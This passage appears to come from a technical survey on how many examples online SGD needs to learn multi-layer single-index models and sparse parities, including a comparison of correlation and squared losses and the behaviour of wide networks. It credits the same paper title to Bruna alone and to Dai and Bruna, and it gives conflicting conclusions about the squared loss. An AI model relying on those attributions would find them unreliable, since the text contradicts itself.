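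Structure can also raise the exponent. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) studies a teacher with K layers, each with its own hidden direction. For K = 2, the input is d patches of d numbers each. The first layer takes the dot product of each patch with the same weight vector and applies an activation, which gives d numbers. The second layer takes the dot product of those numbers with another weight vector and applies the activation again. This is a simple convolutional network whose patches don't overlap.

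The activation has information exponent 1, so a single layer would have no long plateau. But when K layers train together, their overlaps drive one another, as multiplied weights do. Early in training, they grow roughly as

dm_j/dt = C·(product of the other layers' overlaps),

for some constant C. If all the overlaps are equal, this is growth of order K.

Bruna proves that online SGD needs about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithms, when it trains all layers at once with the correlation loss. The theorem assumes that the hidden directions are spread over many coordinates and that the random start is favourable, which happens with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows. The number of examples needed is small compared with the size of each input. With d = 100 and K = 3, each example contains a million numbers, and about 10,000 examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms.

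The squared loss works less well here than the correlation loss, although the two give almost the same equation for single neurons with Gaussian inputs. The average square of the network's output depends slightly on its weights because the inputs to the later layers are not exactly Gaussian. At a random start, this dependence creates a push of order d^(−1/2) that is unrelated to the target, whereas the useful push is of order d^(−(K−1)/2). For K = 3 and d = 10,000, the sizes are 0.01 and 0.0001. Bruna concludes that the efficiency of SGD does not carry over to the squared loss for K above 2.

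In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, Dai and Bruna (2026) prove that the squared loss succeeds for K = 2, with order d(log d)² examples bringing both overlaps to a sizeable value. If the two growth equations have the same constant, the sum of the overlaps grows exponentially while their difference shrinks at the same rate. For example, overlaps that start at 0.015 and 0.005 are both within 1% of 0.1 once their sum has grown tenfold, so neither layer learns its feature first. With more layers, the overlaps also even out as they grow, like multiplied weights.

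This depends on the activation having information exponent 1. With a higher exponent, the useful push at a random start is smaller than the error from treating the second layer's inputs as Gaussian. In Dai and Bruna's simulations of this case, online SGD did not learn the target.

### Wide networks without a plateau

Some very wide networks show no plateau even on a sparse parity. In one such task, each input is 50 random signs and the label is the product of three of them. ReLU networks trained on this task stay close to chance for a long time and then improve abruptly, at every batch size. With 1,000 neurons and activation z³, validation error instead falls gradually from early on, and it falls faster with more neurons or larger batches.

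One possible explanation is that no neuron in such a network needs to align with the three relevant inputs. There are 20,876 different products of at most three of the 50 inputs, counting the constant. A network of 1,000 neurons has 52,000 weights and biases, and with the activation z³, a small change to any of them changes the output by a combination of these products. Many small changes can therefore produce the right product while each neuron keeps roughly its initial direction. Ten neurons have only 520 weights and biases, far too few for this. Plain ReLU lacks the degree-3 part, and small biases restore only a little of it, so small changes to the weights and biases don't help a ReLU network much.

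If this explanation is right, the wide network avoids the plateau but does not lower the exponent. A network that keeps its initial directions works like a linear model with fixed features, and *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials* notes that such models need about d^q examples to learn a target of degree q. For q = 3 that is about d³ examples, more than the d² that online SGD needs.

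Selection would also disappear. In a wide linear model of this kind, with inputs that favour no direction, the error on each feature shrinks at a percentage rate that depends only on the feature's degree. Errors on strong and weak features of the same degree would then shrink at the same percentage rate, and a neuron's head start would have no effect.

Increasing width alone sped up learning far less than proportionally in ReLU networks with up to three million neurons, trained on three-bit parities of 30 to 50 inputs. The extra neurons mainly made unusually long waits before learning rarer, as expected if a wide network depends on its luckiest neuron.
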